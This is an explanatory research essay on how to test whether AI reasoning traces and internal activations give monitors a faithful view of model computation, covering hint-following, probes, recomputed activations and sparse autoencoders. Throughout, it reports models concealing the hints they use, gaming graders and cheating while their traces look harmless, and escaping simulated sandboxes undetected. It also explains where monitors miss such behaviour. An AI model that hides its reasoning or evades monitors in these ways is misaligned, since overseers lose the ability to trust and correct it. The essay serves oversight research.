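A search found no published experiment of this kind, though one may exist. The closest it found was *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025), which tested monitors on an agent carrying out malicious tasks on a computer. The monitors detected more of the tasks when they could read the agent's reasoning, and more still when they worked from a summary. The gain from the summary was larger for Claude 4 Sonnet than for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

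That result concerns a different sort of summary from the one a provider writes for users. As part of the monitoring, the researchers' system summarized individual interactions and then combined the summaries into a report on the overall pattern, which is closer to extracting suspicious passages. The reported score also counts only the malicious tasks that the monitor detected, so a monitor that became more suspicious of everything would appear to improve.

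Results from an open-weight model may not carry over exactly to a commercial one, because the provider's summariser and its instructions are private. The researcher can at least match the degree of compression. Anthropic charges customers for the full reasoning even when it returns only a summary, so the researcher can roughly estimate from the bill how much text the summary replaced. The researcher can also record where the evidence appears in the trace. On Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models, the first few lines of the returned reasoning are more detailed than the rest, so the summary may be more likely to omit a passage near the end.

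## Testing whether written reasoning reflects the computation

Even a complete raw trace can mislead a monitor, because a model can write steps that didn't affect its answer or rely on considerations it never writes down. Adding monitors may not reveal either problem, since they all read the same trace. Researchers instead alter the trace or the question and check whether the answer changes.

### Cutting, editing and replacing the trace

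In the simplest test, the researcher stops the trace partway, adds words such as "The final answer is:", and records the probability the model gives to each option. Repeating this at 20 evenly spaced points shows when the model's answer stopped changing.

Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 95% by the end of its reasoning trace. If C already had 94% before the model wrote anything, the model didn't need the trace to choose it, and the trace may be a justification written afterwards. If C started at 3% and jumped to 90% two-thirds of the way through, the model needed the first two-thirds, and what it wrote after that didn't produce the answer.

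An early answer means that a monitor can't count on finding the real reason in the text. It doesn't prove that the trace is false, because a model that could have answered at once may still have worked through the problem in writing. A late jump is also ambiguous, because every extra token gives the model another pass through its layers, whatever the token is. To check whether the words mattered, the researcher can replace the same stretch of trace with meaningless filler of equal length. If the model still arrives at C, the extra passes were enough without the words.

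Editing a step tests more directly whether the model uses its written reasoning. Suppose a trace multiplies 17 by 24 to get 408, and the next step is to add 9. The researcher changes 408 to 418 and lets the model continue. An answer of 427 shows that the model used the number in its trace. An answer of 417 could mean that the model corrected the error, that it already had the product in its activations, or that it never used that line. A placebo edit, which rewords the line but keeps the number, checks whether any disturbance would change the answer.

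A positive result shows only that the model's answer depends on the step the researcher edited. Editing steps can't reveal influences that the trace omits. For example, a model could depend on every line of arithmetic in its trace and still have chosen its answer partly because a professor endorsed it.

A more drastic test replaces the whole trace with one from another problem to see whether its content affects the answer. If accuracy holds up, the model can do without a trace for the problem it is solving. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) made the replacement during training. They trained small models from scratch on artificial school maths problems for which a program can check every step. Some models learned from traces for unrelated problems. These models still answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly, although none of their traces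 was a valid solution.

Accuracy fell well below that average on longer problems. The models solved nearly every problem with up to four operations but only 20% of those with 15, where always answering zero would score about 15%. They needed a relevant trace for long problems but not for short ones. Even an incorrect trace can help. When the researchers shuffled only 10% of the training material, the models were as accurate as normally trained ones, even on problems longer than any in training, and again no trace passed the checks.

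Normal training didn't guarantee valid traces either. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of correct answers came with an invalid trace, and more than half of those traces had flawless syntax and arithmetic. In one problem, each salt marsh has 21 manatees and each manatee has 21 salivary glands. A trace that added the number of manatees instead of the number of glands when counting a manatee's organs would still reach the right total, and a monitor that checked only the arithmetic would pass it. Puduppully and colleagues acknowledge that an invalid trace doesn't show what the model computed internally. Their models were also tiny by current standards, so the percentages probably don't apply to commercial models.

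### Predicting answers to altered questions

Another test leaves the trace alone and changes the question. If a trace describes what a model bases its decisions on, it should help a reader predict the model's answers to similar questions. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* uses this test on tasks such as predicting diabetes from a patient's record. A second model, the predictor, sees one patient's record and the first model's answer. It then has to guess the first model's answer for a similar patient, who might differ only in having a higher genetic risk. It guesses once without the trace and once with it. The score is the share of its errors that the trace removes:

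gain = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the trace and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%.

Only some of the remaining 21 points of error can come from the trace. If the first model gives its most common answer in only 90% of repeated runs, no predictor can be right more than 90% of the time, so 10 of the 21 points come from the model's inconsistency. A better trace or a better predictor might remove the other 11, and testing several predictors on the same traces helps show which. In the paper, traces from three open models gave gains of 30–38%, against ceilings of 64–73%.

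A researcher who doesn't measure the ceiling can blame the trace when the model's answers have become erratic. The paper reports that after the same models were trained to reason in fewer tokens, the gain fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings. In most cases where it fell, more than half of the loss came from a lower ceiling. Before this training, one model answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the rest, and its traces gave glucose as the deciding factor. After training, it answered yes in about half of the samples for prediabetic patients and a quarter of those for patients with normal glucose. Its traces still presented glucose as the main risk factor for the prediabetic patients, but its answers no longer reliably followed from that reasoning, and the gain dropped from 76.7% to 11.8%.

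A high gain shows that the trace contains information about how the model decides, whether or not the model used the text to decide. A low gain with a high ceiling means that the trace lacks that information or the predictor can't use it. The average can still mislead, because it includes many altered questions that leave the answer unchanged. Where the alteration did change the answer, predictions made with the original models' traces were 2–3 points worse than predictions made without a trace, while a perfect predictor would have gained 6–10 points. An overseer would most like to know what changed the answer in these cases.

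### The argument from necessity

Running such tests on every task takes a lot of resources, so it would help to know in advance when a trace is trustworthy. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule based on whether a trace rationalises an answer or computes it. A model that can reach an answer without writing can put anything in the trace, but when a task needs more consecutive steps than the model can do internally, it has to write some of them down. If seriously harmful behaviour needs that many steps, a monitor should be able to read the reasoning behind it.

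This argument assumes that dangerous tasks exceed what a model can do without writing out its reasoning, that the model has to write down the part a monitor needs to see, and that the writing stays legible. Later work has raised doubts about all three assumptions.

Emmons and colleagues supported the rule with a variation on the hint test. A simple hint states a wrong answer outright, while a complex hint requires the model to calculate it. For instance, a complex hint might number the letters from A = 0 and give the answer as the letter numbered (X + D) mod 4. X is 23 and D is 3, so the result is 26 mod 4 = 2, which is C. Gemini models often followed simple hints without mentioning them in the trace. They chose the answer from a complex hint only slightly more often than they did with no hint, and when they did follow one, the trace showed the calculation.

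### How often models follow a hint and how often they conceal it

In *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks* (2026), Dhoot repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. Dhoot used only questions the model could answer correctly in at least two of four attempts, because a model that didn't know the answer could pick the hinted option by chance. This filter roughly halved the apparent rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash followed complex hints.

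The main result held. With simple hints, gpt-oss-120b chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint 3 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when given no hint. For GPT-5.5, the difference was 38 points. With complex hints, the largest difference for any model was about 5 points.

The rate at which a model silently follows hints depends on how often it follows them and how often it conceals doing so. Suppose model A follows 80 hints out of 100 and conceals this in 10% of those cases, while model B follows 10 and conceals it in 80%. Each silently follows eight hints, but a monitor that looks for admissions could catch 90% of the cases in which A followed a hint and only 20% of those in which B did. Dhoot found that the two tendencies don't go together. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but concealed this at an average rate, whereas GPT-5.5 concealed it most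 often but followed them only moderately often. The concealment rate is more useful for diagnosing misses, since each concealed case may be a failure of the proxy.

The low rate for complex hints doesn't prove that models can't use them secretly. A model may ignore such a hint because it can't decode the hint or because decoding isn't worth the effort. Dhoot therefore measured how much each model needed its trace, using the difference between its accuracy at decoding hints with a trace and its accuracy when forced to answer immediately. The tests used five kinds of hint, each at three levels of difficulty.

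Whether a model needed a trace depended on the model as well as the task. Most models needed one for hints based on multiplying large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Some of these hints are easier than they look. One requires computing 381 × 350 mod 4, which depends only on the last two digits of each number. When divided by 4, 81 leaves a remainder of 1 and 50 leaves 2, so the answer is 2. This shortcut may partly explain why adding digits made little difference to accuracy. Researchers should measure whether a task needs a trace, not infer it from how hard the task looks.

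Models were also fairly open even when they could decode the hint silently, and no combination of model and task had a concealment rate above 30%. Their openness in these tests therefore seems to owe a lot to habit. Korbak and colleagues treat habit and necessity as separate reasons to expect informative traces. Habit is a less secure basis for monitoring, because further training could remove it without making the model worse at the task.

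### Necessary traces that leave out a cause

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, object that a model may need its trace for one part of a task but not for the part the monitor checks. They distinguish four levels of necessity, illustrated here by a model that diagnoses patients and a monitor that must determine whether a patient's age influenced the diagnosis.

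| Level | What the model needs the trace for | How age might enter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could make the diagnosis at once, age included |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model converts laboratory values in writing, then takes age into account in one silent step |
| 2 | Processing the influence of age | Age slightly biases many written steps that are mainly about something else |
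| 3 | A long run of consecutive steps mainly about age | The model has to reason about age at length |

Emmons and colleagues very probably tested level 3, since decoding a complex hint takes several steps devoted to the hint. The new experiments tested the lower levels. In one experiment, the open model Qwen3-8B assigned patients to one of ten thyroid conditions based on 22 facts. The researchers counted the trace as necessary only if the model gave the correct diagnosis less than 1% probability when it had to answer without one. Such a trace can't be a rationalisation of an answer the model already had.

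The researchers then removed one fact at a time from a patient's record and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis, using about 1,000 traces for each estimate. They applied the same formula they had used to find the minimum share of answers due to a hint. On average, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never used either fact in its written reasoning. The language model that checked this did not count merely repeating a fact as using it, as models often repeat facts when they copy out the record at the start.

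Bürger and colleagues tested whether the patient's sex affected the answer only in a single unwritten step at the end, as in level 1. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and cut each one at the point where its early answer stopped changing. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt, kept the trace fixed, and asked for the answer. If sex acted only at the last step, adding it then should have had nearly its full effect. Sex had about 7% of its full effect, and the thyroxine entry had about 14%. Most of the influence therefore came through the written trace, as in level 2, although the trace didn't mention it.

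This result makes it harder to diagnose why a monitor missed something. A patient's sex might make the model slightly more likely to consider one condition, and nobody could tell why from a single trace. Someone who compared hundreds of traces with and without that fact might detect the difference. A monitor that reads only one run can't make that comparison, so its miss is probably a proxy failure, even though the model needed the trace to reach its answer.

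The finding narrows the argument from necessity more than it refutes it. Bürger and colleagues still expect monitoring to work when a behaviour needs enough consecutive steps devoted to it, unless training has put direct pressure on the trace or the model can write something unrelated while it reasons. Planning a complicated sabotage may need that many steps, but favouring one group of patients evidently doesn't. Nobody has yet measured whether most dangerous behaviours do.

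Researchers could also disagree about how much a trace should mention. Bürger and colleagues counted a fact as a key influence if it raised the chance of the correct answer by more than eight percentage points, and they concede that "key influence" is a vague concept. Their score doesn't penalise false claims of influence, so a trace that listed all 22 facts as influences would get a perfect score. The largest model they tested had 31 billion parameters, and all the tasks were harmless.

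### What models can now solve without writing

The argument from necessity also depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and that limit has risen considerably. AISI's December 2026 tests rated the difficulty of maths problems by estimating how long a strong competition student would need to solve them. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

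By this measure, every earlier model would have needed to write something down to do a task that takes such a student 20 minutes, so an innocent trace was some evidence of innocent reasoning. Astra might do the whole task silently, so the same trace is much weaker evidence. The argument still holds for longer tasks, but a developer can no longer assume that a safety case based on an older model's limit applies to a new one. The jump from 6 to 40 minutes is good evidence that silent reasoning has improved, but weaker evidence about how elaborate a plan a model could hide, because minutes of competition maths don't convert directly into minutes of planning an attack.

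Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their traces when AISI told them to, although they struggled to do so throughout traces tens of thousands of words long. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

Monitoring actions doesn't fully make up for less informative traces. In another AISI test, models tried to break out of simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor read only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Those percentages exclude refusals, and Mythos 5.2, tested with its safeguards off, refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.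 凤凰网 reports that AISI still considers monitoring useful when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, a position close to the narrowed version of the argument from necessity.

The limit will probably keep rising. Pachocki and colleagues found that silent reasoning improves as base models get better at predicting text, which developers pursue anyway. They found that it also improves with some changes in architecture. One candidate is looping, in which each token passes through the same layers several times. If the 60-layer model in the earlier example looped through its layers four times for each token, it could do 240 dependent steps, rather than 60, without writing anything.

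Evidence that looping makes traces less informative is mixed so far. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, told a small looped model to hide that it had relied on a user's guess. When they doubled the number of loops from four to eight, the model's monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic problems but changed little on several other tasks. Looped models were not consistently harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth.

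### Penalties that reach the written reasoning

A model's reasoning trace can become less informative even when its ability to reason silently hasn't changed. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applies the penalty to its written reasoning too. Before the penalty, the model took 100 shortcuts on a fixed set of tasks, and 90 of them appeared in its traces. After the penalty, it takes 60 on the same tasks and 30 appear, so the share that appears falls from 90% to 50%.

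If a monitor catches every shortcut that a trace mentions, its alarms fall from 90 to 30, and the developer might conclude that the penalty has removed two-thirds of the shortcuts. But the number of correct alarms depends on three things:

correct alarms = shortcuts taken × share revealed in the trace × share of those that the monitor catches

The developer wants the first factor to fall. Here the second also falls, from 90% to 50%, and an alarm count can't separate the two changes. Under the penalty, the model can improve its reward by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them.

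In this example, the model really takes only 40% fewer shortcuts, and the number it takes silently triples from 10 to 30.

The monitor makes no reading errors, so all 30 misses are proxy failures. A developer can find them by checking the outputs directly, for instance with tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning risks creating such misses, which is a reason not to do it.

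### Whether a trace has to cause the answer

A trace might be useful to a monitor even if it plays no part in producing the answer. If a model has settled on its answer before it writes any tokens, a developer could still make it write an explanation before the answer. One objection is that readers would mistake the explanation for the reasoning that led to the answer, so an empty trace would be less misleading. The developer could avoid that by asking for the explanation after the answer, but the explanation might still be false.

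If written reasoning counts only when it helped produce the answer, and monitors read only text, models would have to write down everything they compute. They can't, because they do a great deal of computation before producing their first token. Banning looped architectures would limit how much more they could compute without writing it down, but it wouldn't remove that initial computation. The alternative is to monitor activations as well, for instance with probes that detect what the written reasoning omits.

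The experiments suggest that a model's writing doesn't have to influence its behavior to be useful for oversight, and that such influence isn't enough to make it useful. Ghosh's agents wrote their final reports after the code, so the reports can't have caused the cheating, yet a monitor could have caught all 55 cheats from them. The thyroid traces did help produce the diagnoses but didn't reveal the influence of the patient's sex.

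Causation matters mainly because it makes a trace harder to falsify. If a model needs to write out certain steps, it will do worse at the task without them, unless it learns to do them silently or in encoded text. A voluntary admission can be left out without hurting performance, and a training penalty may teach the model to do so. Researchers should therefore retest any monitor that depends on such admissions, this time instructing the model to conceal what it is doing.

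## Testing whether saved activations reflect the computation

When a trace leaves out what drove an answer, the activations may still contain the evidence. Researchers usually look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Probes were first used to find where a network represents a piece of information. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes their later use as safety monitors, which need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes.

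Saved activations are still a proxy for the model's computation. A probe's high score can come from information that the model never used or that was already clear from the text.

### How a probe reaches a verdict

To build a detector of harmful requests, Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, ran open models on 450 prompts, 200 of them unsafe. For each prompt, Tsatsos took the activations at one layer and averaged them over the last eight tokens, which gave a single list, x, of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers. After rescaling the numbers, a standard method called logistic regression learned a weight for each one (together called w) and an offset, b. The probe's score is

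w·x + b

where w·x means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. A score above zero means "unsafe".

Suppose the list had only three numbers, x = (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (0.8, 0.5, −0.4) and an offset of −0.3. The score would be 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.3 = 0.6, which logistic regression converts to a 65% probability of "unsafe". Adding (5, −8, 0) to x would leave the score at 0.6, because 0.8 × 5 and 0.5 × −8 cancel out. A large change in the activations can therefore leave a probe's score the same. If the score is close to zero, even a small change can flip the verdict.

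In Qwen2.5-14B, which has 48 layers, the best layer ranged from 27 to 45 depending on which prompts Tsatsos trained on. *Why2Speak* (2026) chooses the layer from the training data alone to avoid inflating the test score.

The choice of tokens also affects what a probe detects. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao, 2026) studied models fine-tuned on examples of gaming a grader. The probe's signal was strongest early in the reasoning in Llama, but rose towards the end in Qwen. A probe that read only the opening tokens would miss much of Qwen's signal.

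Averaging can hide a brief signal. Wilhelm and colleagues calculate a probability of cheating for every token at every monitored layer, average them all, and flag the run if the result is at least 0.5. Suppose the probability is 0.95 on 20 tokens where the model plans a cheat and 0.05 on the other 980. The average is 0.068, so the monitor does not flag the run. This is a method failure, because a different rule could use the 20 high scores. If someone had averaged the activations before saving them, nobody could recover the activations for those 20 tokens, and the same miss would be a proxy failure.

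### What can change when activations are recomputed

In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) calculate that one layer's activations from a model with 70 billion parameters would fill 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each. Saving the transcripts takes much less space, and someone who needs the activations later can feed the transcripts back into the model.

In principle, a model produces the same activations when it rereads text all at once as when it writes that text one token at a time, because the activations at each position depend only on the model's learned constants and the text up to that point. Li and colleagues recorded activations while a model reread its reasoning, which was therefore harmless if everything else stayed the same. In practice, several things can change.

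**Rounding.** Computers store activations to a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, ran three open models with different numerical formats and batch sizes (how many texts the hardware processes together). In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing only the batch size moved the activations by about 1%. Across all comparisons on identical prompts, only 0.08% of the probes' classifications changed.

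Rounding matters far more if the researcher has the model regenerate its answer instead of feeding in the saved one. A tiny difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, and the texts diverge after that. At the 20th generated token, 12.9% of probe verdicts differed between runs whose text had diverged, compared with 0.15% between runs whose text matched. Khatri's probes detected sentiment and spam, which are easy to classify, so probes for subtler properties would probably be less stable.

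Lorup (2026), in *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache*, compared live and recomputed states in a 14-billion-parameter model working on 200 science questions. Partway through each question, Lorup saved the numbers the model had stored for attention and also recomputed them from the same tokens in one pass. In bfloat16, the two versions typically differed by about 1.2%. The model then continued from each version, always choosing the most likely token. The continuations differed on 166 of the 200 questions and the final answers on 49, but the number of correct answers was nearly the same (93 and 95). With 32-bit numbers, no continuations differed.

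That 1.2% is close to the disturbance that Khatri's probes tolerated, so a probe would probably give the same result on either version. Rounding is a bigger risk in experiments that edit a recomputed state and let the model continue, because it could change the answer by itself. These experiments need a control in which the researcher recomputes the state but edits nothing.

Ong and colleagues compared activations saved during generation with activations recomputed in one pass. They counted how many of the 128 largest values in the last layer differed between the two sets in their exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its rough size.

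| What differed in the recomputation | Share of values that disagreed |
|---|---|
| Only hardware or software | 22% at most |
| The system prompt | 52% at least |
| The model | 97.7% at least |

Even a short instruction to always praise tacos was enough to reach 52%. A researcher who leaves out the system prompt is therefore studying a noticeably different computation, even if the visible conversation is identical. Formatting can matter too. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) describes a pipeline that accidentally inserted the token marking the start of a text twice. With the extra token, a probe on a Mistral model performed at chance, and fixing the error changed both the probe's score and the choice of layer.

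The available checkpoint of a model may not be the one that produced the transcript. Tsatsos trained probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each. In the later versions, the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUC, which measures how well they rank unsafe prompts above safe ones, changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set and 0.053 on a new test set.

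The threshold transferred less well. On harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes raised false alarms 29–42% of the time with the base models and 38–68% with the versions trained to reason. The steady ranking score also means that a probe can do well on activations from the wrong version of a model, so its success doesn't show that the activations were the right ones.

**Text that the model did not write.** *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (2025) reports that probes trained on text from Llama 3.1 8B did poorly on two other models, and that training on each model's own text helped substantially. The models may also represent the same text differently, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of who wrote it. Still, a probe trained on scripted lies might learn to detect sentences to which the model assigns low probability, which wouldn't help when the model lies in its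 own words.

### Comparing live and recomputed activations

A researcher can check for all of these problems by saving live activations for a sample of runs, perhaps 300, including both good and bad behaviour. The exact tokens, system prompt, checkpoint and numerical format should be saved with them. After recomputing the activations from the transcripts, the researcher compares each pair of lists:

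relative difference = length of (live − recomputed) / length of live

The researcher also needs to compare the probe's verdicts run by run, because changes that cancel out don't show up in total accuracy. At the 20th token in Khatri's tests, accuracy changed by an average of 0.31 percentage points, while 2.76% of verdicts changed. If none of 300 verdicts changes, the true rate of changed verdicts is very probably below 1%.

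Two further comparisons help interpret the relative difference. Recomputing the same activations twice shows how much they vary when nothing has changed, and deliberately leaving out the system prompt shows how large the difference is when the inputs don't match. Suppose repeats are identical, live and recomputed activations differ by 1%, and removing the system prompt produces a difference of 30%. The 1% is probably rounding. If live and recomputed activations had differed by 30%, something would be missing from the recomputation, and the researcher could restore the likely omissions one at a time.

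A large difference that leaves a probe's verdicts unchanged may be acceptable for that probe, but another probe could depend on the part that changed. The researcher can also run a lightweight check on the runs outside the sample. Ong and colleagues compress the largest activations into a fingerprint of 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, though they warn that slight fine-tuning is harder to detect than a change of model.

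### Three claims that need different controls

Accurate recomputation only establishes that the probe's input is genuine. When the probe then detects cheating, three separate claims might follow.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The activations contain the information | Train the same probe on shuffled labels |
| The model uses it | Remove the probe's direction, then random directions, and compare the behaviour |
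| The probe reads more than the visible text | Train a classifier on the text alone, or compare runs with identical visible text |

A probe can test whether saved activations contain a piece of information. But a probe with 5,000 weights can usually fit 450 examples perfectly even if their labels are random, so only its score on new examples is evidence. To estimate the scores chance would produce, the researcher shuffles the training labels and repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. If the real score beats all N shuffled scores, the p-value is 1/(N + 1). *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 20 shuffles, so its p-value can't go below 1/21, or about 0.048. Reaching 0.001 takes 999 shuffles.

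That analysis also shuffles labels only among items of similar length and frequency. Probes trained on the shuffled labels therefore keep any accuracy that comes from length and frequency, and the real probe has to exceed that accuracy.

Test accuracy can be misleading when near-identical examples are split between the training and test sets. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* used pairs of nearly identical examples with opposite labels. When a random split separated the pairs, accuracy at one layer was 24%, well below chance. Keeping each pair in the same set raised it to 56%.

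A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent. In *Before the Choice* (2026), a model chose competently between two actions, but a probe for a related intermediate target scored only 0.020, compared with 0.195 for a classifier given features of the text and the model's choice. A follow-up found that the probe's design made it insensitive to the labels' identities.

**Whether the model uses it.** Because probes can detect unused information, as Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Before the Word*, points out, the researcher removes the probe's direction from the activations while the model runs. If u is w rescaled to length one, the edited activation is

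x − (x·u)u

Suppose a model normally cheats in 50 of 100 runs, but in only 20 after a researcher removes the probe's direction from its activations. If removing random directions instead leaves the count between 47 and 52, the model was probably using something along the probe's direction. The researcher should also check that the model can still do ordinary tasks, because a damaged model might cheat less by failing at everything.

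Removing a random direction can be too weak a control. In a list of 5,000 numbers, a random direction accounts for about one part in 5,000 of the squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. A fairer control is a random change as large as the real one, or one that uses directions learned for unrelated properties. Tsatsos built 38 such directions for a different purpose, using labels like whether a prompt begins with "How".

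If removing the probe's direction makes no difference, the model may hold the same information elsewhere. Activation patching, a broader alternative, copies activations from one run into another. Lorup swapped the entire stored state between live and recomputed runs. In all 67 tested cases where the continuations had differed, each continuation then followed the swapped-in state. The difference was therefore in the stored state, but swapping the whole state can't identify which part mattered.

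Tsatsos compared the probes with classifiers that read only the text. The main test set is hard for keyword detectors because its safe prompts contain alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?"). The best text-only classifier had a ranking score of 0.728 on this set, and the probes scored 0.878–0.931. On a second set of prompts, the classifier scored 0.640 and the probes 0.669–0.840, so the lowest-scoring probe had almost no advantage. Earlier probes for malicious inputs did worse in *False Sense of Security* (2025). Their accuracy was above 98% on familiar data but fell by 15 to 99 points on new data.

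The text-only classifier must see all the text available to the probe. *Why2Speak* reports that its probes beat a classifier of the input text by a small margin before the model reasons and by a large one afterwards. By then the model has written a reasoning trace, which the classifier doesn't see, so the comparison can't show whether the extra information was in that trace. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) makes a closer comparison in identifying the kind of reasoning step in a passage. On Qwen3-8B, a probe scored 0.937, compared with 0.849 for a classifier of the passage's words and 0.718 for the passage's position alone.

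Wilhelm and colleagues checked their probe against GPT-4o's judgments of the finished answers, treating those judgments as correct. GPT-4o made them by reading the text, so agreement with them can't show that the probe detects anything missing from the text.

A stricter control gives the monitor identical text in every run. The same model given the same full text produces the same activations apart from rounding, so something the monitor doesn't see has to differ. For instance, the researcher could put a professor's endorsement in a hidden system prompt for half the runs and force the model to continue from the same trace in all of them. Anyone who sees only the trace can do no better than 50% at identifying which runs had the endorsement. A successful probe would be using information that the trace lacks, but it might only be detecting that the prompt mentioned a professor, so the researcher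 would still have to test whether the endorsement affected the answer.

### When a probe succeeds and a trace monitor fails

When a probe flags a cheat that every trace monitor missed, either the trace lacked the evidence (a proxy failure) or the monitors overlooked it. If a simple text classifier, trained on the same examples as the probe, also flags the cheat from the trace, the evidence was there. If the classifier also misses it, a proxy failure is more likely, although a better reader might still find evidence in the trace. A probe's success doesn't make the trace any easier to monitor, as Li and colleagues' study of security code shows.

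*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, from a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, studied open models that kept cheating while their reasoning traces looked harmless to a monitor. Linear probes on activations from the reasoning still caught most of the cheats. The tests used basic programming problems that the models could have solved honestly and a task where only cheating earned a reward.

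This is consistent with the trace failing as a proxy for the computation, but the abstract doesn't give an exact detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a text-only baseline. The false-alarm rate needs particular care in the second environment, where honest runs may be rare. The activations of the reasoning and the answer diverged when models cheated, so a probe trained on one may not work on the other.

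Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built a testbed of nine tasks that measure what a reasoning trace reveals about a model's behaviour. They compared probes against GPT-5.2 reading the trace and against a text-only classifier based on word frequencies. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, their paper on the testbed, reports that language-model monitors and human reviewers often did no better than chance, and that no method was best on every task.

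The labels come from repeated sampling. In one task, the monitor reads part of a reasoning trace by Qwen3-32B and predicts whether the model will stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens. The researchers continued each partial trace 50 times and kept it only if at least 45 continuations agreed, either by stopping soon or by continuing well past 100 tokens. They also balanced the two groups by length, since longer traces are more likely to be near their end.

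These are the results for five of the tasks when the methods had been trained or tuned on a different kind of material:

| What the monitor has to predict | Result | Likely reason trace monitors failed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Qwen is about to stop reasoning | Probes and word frequencies far ahead of GPT-5.2 | Method failure |
| Whether Gemma 3 27B, told repeatedly that it is wrong, will use a command to delete itself | Two probes ahead on verdicts, but similar to GPT-5.2 on ranking | Mostly a badly set threshold |
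| Whether a professor's hint swayed the answer | A probe ahead of GPT-5.2 and word frequencies | Possibly proxy failure |
| Whether a user's opinion swayed the answer | Probes and GPT-5.2 near chance | Unclear |
| Whether the answer is one the model rarely gives | Most methods near chance | Unclear |

On the first task, the probes' ranking scores were all above 0.90, but the word-frequency classifier also did far better than GPT-5.2, so the text contained usable evidence. GPT-5.2 erred mainly by predicting an imminent stop for 93–100% of the partial traces, when the true share was half. A developer who took GPT-5.2's errors as a failure of the proxy would start saving activations when a trained text classifier would have helped.

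The professor task is the best candidate for a proxy failure. The hint always pointed to the correct answer, so a monitor couldn't succeed just by noticing mistakes. Scores are g-mean², adjusted for answers that the model would have given without the hint:

| Method | Familiar questions | New questions (everyday physical tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 reading the trace, without examples | 0.77 | 0.46 |
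| Word frequencies in the trace | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Probe that weights tokens by importance | 0.60 | 0.67 |

On the new questions, the probe beat both methods that read the trace, which suggests that the activations held evidence that the trace lacked or made hard to find. But the probe could instead have learned to recognise questions on which the model was unsure, because the 1,196 new runs covered only 20 questions and their labels depended partly on how strongly the hint shifted answers to each question.

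The same problem arises in the task about a user's opinion, where a baseline using only the model's uncertainty about its answer had a ranking score of 0.83. Activations also carry information from earlier text, which Ivanova and colleagues call text inversion, so a probe may have access to a question that a trace monitor is not given. Giving the monitor the question too and testing how well uncertainty alone predicts the label would help rule out both explanations.

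## Testing sparse features and replacement models

A probe detects only the property its training labels mark. Researchers who want to read an activation without choosing a property in advance often use a sparse autoencoder, which represents the activation as a short list of active features and rebuilds it from that list. They read the features instead of the activation, so they miss anything the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

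### From an activation to a list of features

Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, writes the two steps as

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the activation. The encoder multiplies it by learned weights, W_enc, to get a score for every feature. The function σ keeps a few scores (in one common design, the k largest) and sets the rest to zero. Each feature has a direction, stored in W_dec. The decoder multiplies each direction by its feature's score and adds the results to get the rebuilt activation, ĥ. The b terms are learned offsets. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B that turn 3,584 numbers into 14,336 possible features, with at most 64 active at once. Analysts usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most.

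Suppose an activation has only three numbers, (3, 2, 0.4). One feature stands for "writing code" and points along the first number, and another stands for "test file" and points along the second. The activation rebuilt from these features is (3, 2, 0), and the leftover is (0, 0, 0.4). The leftover is only about 1% of the activation's squared length, but if the third number marked an intention to cheat, the features would show only "writing code" and "test file", with no sign of that intention.

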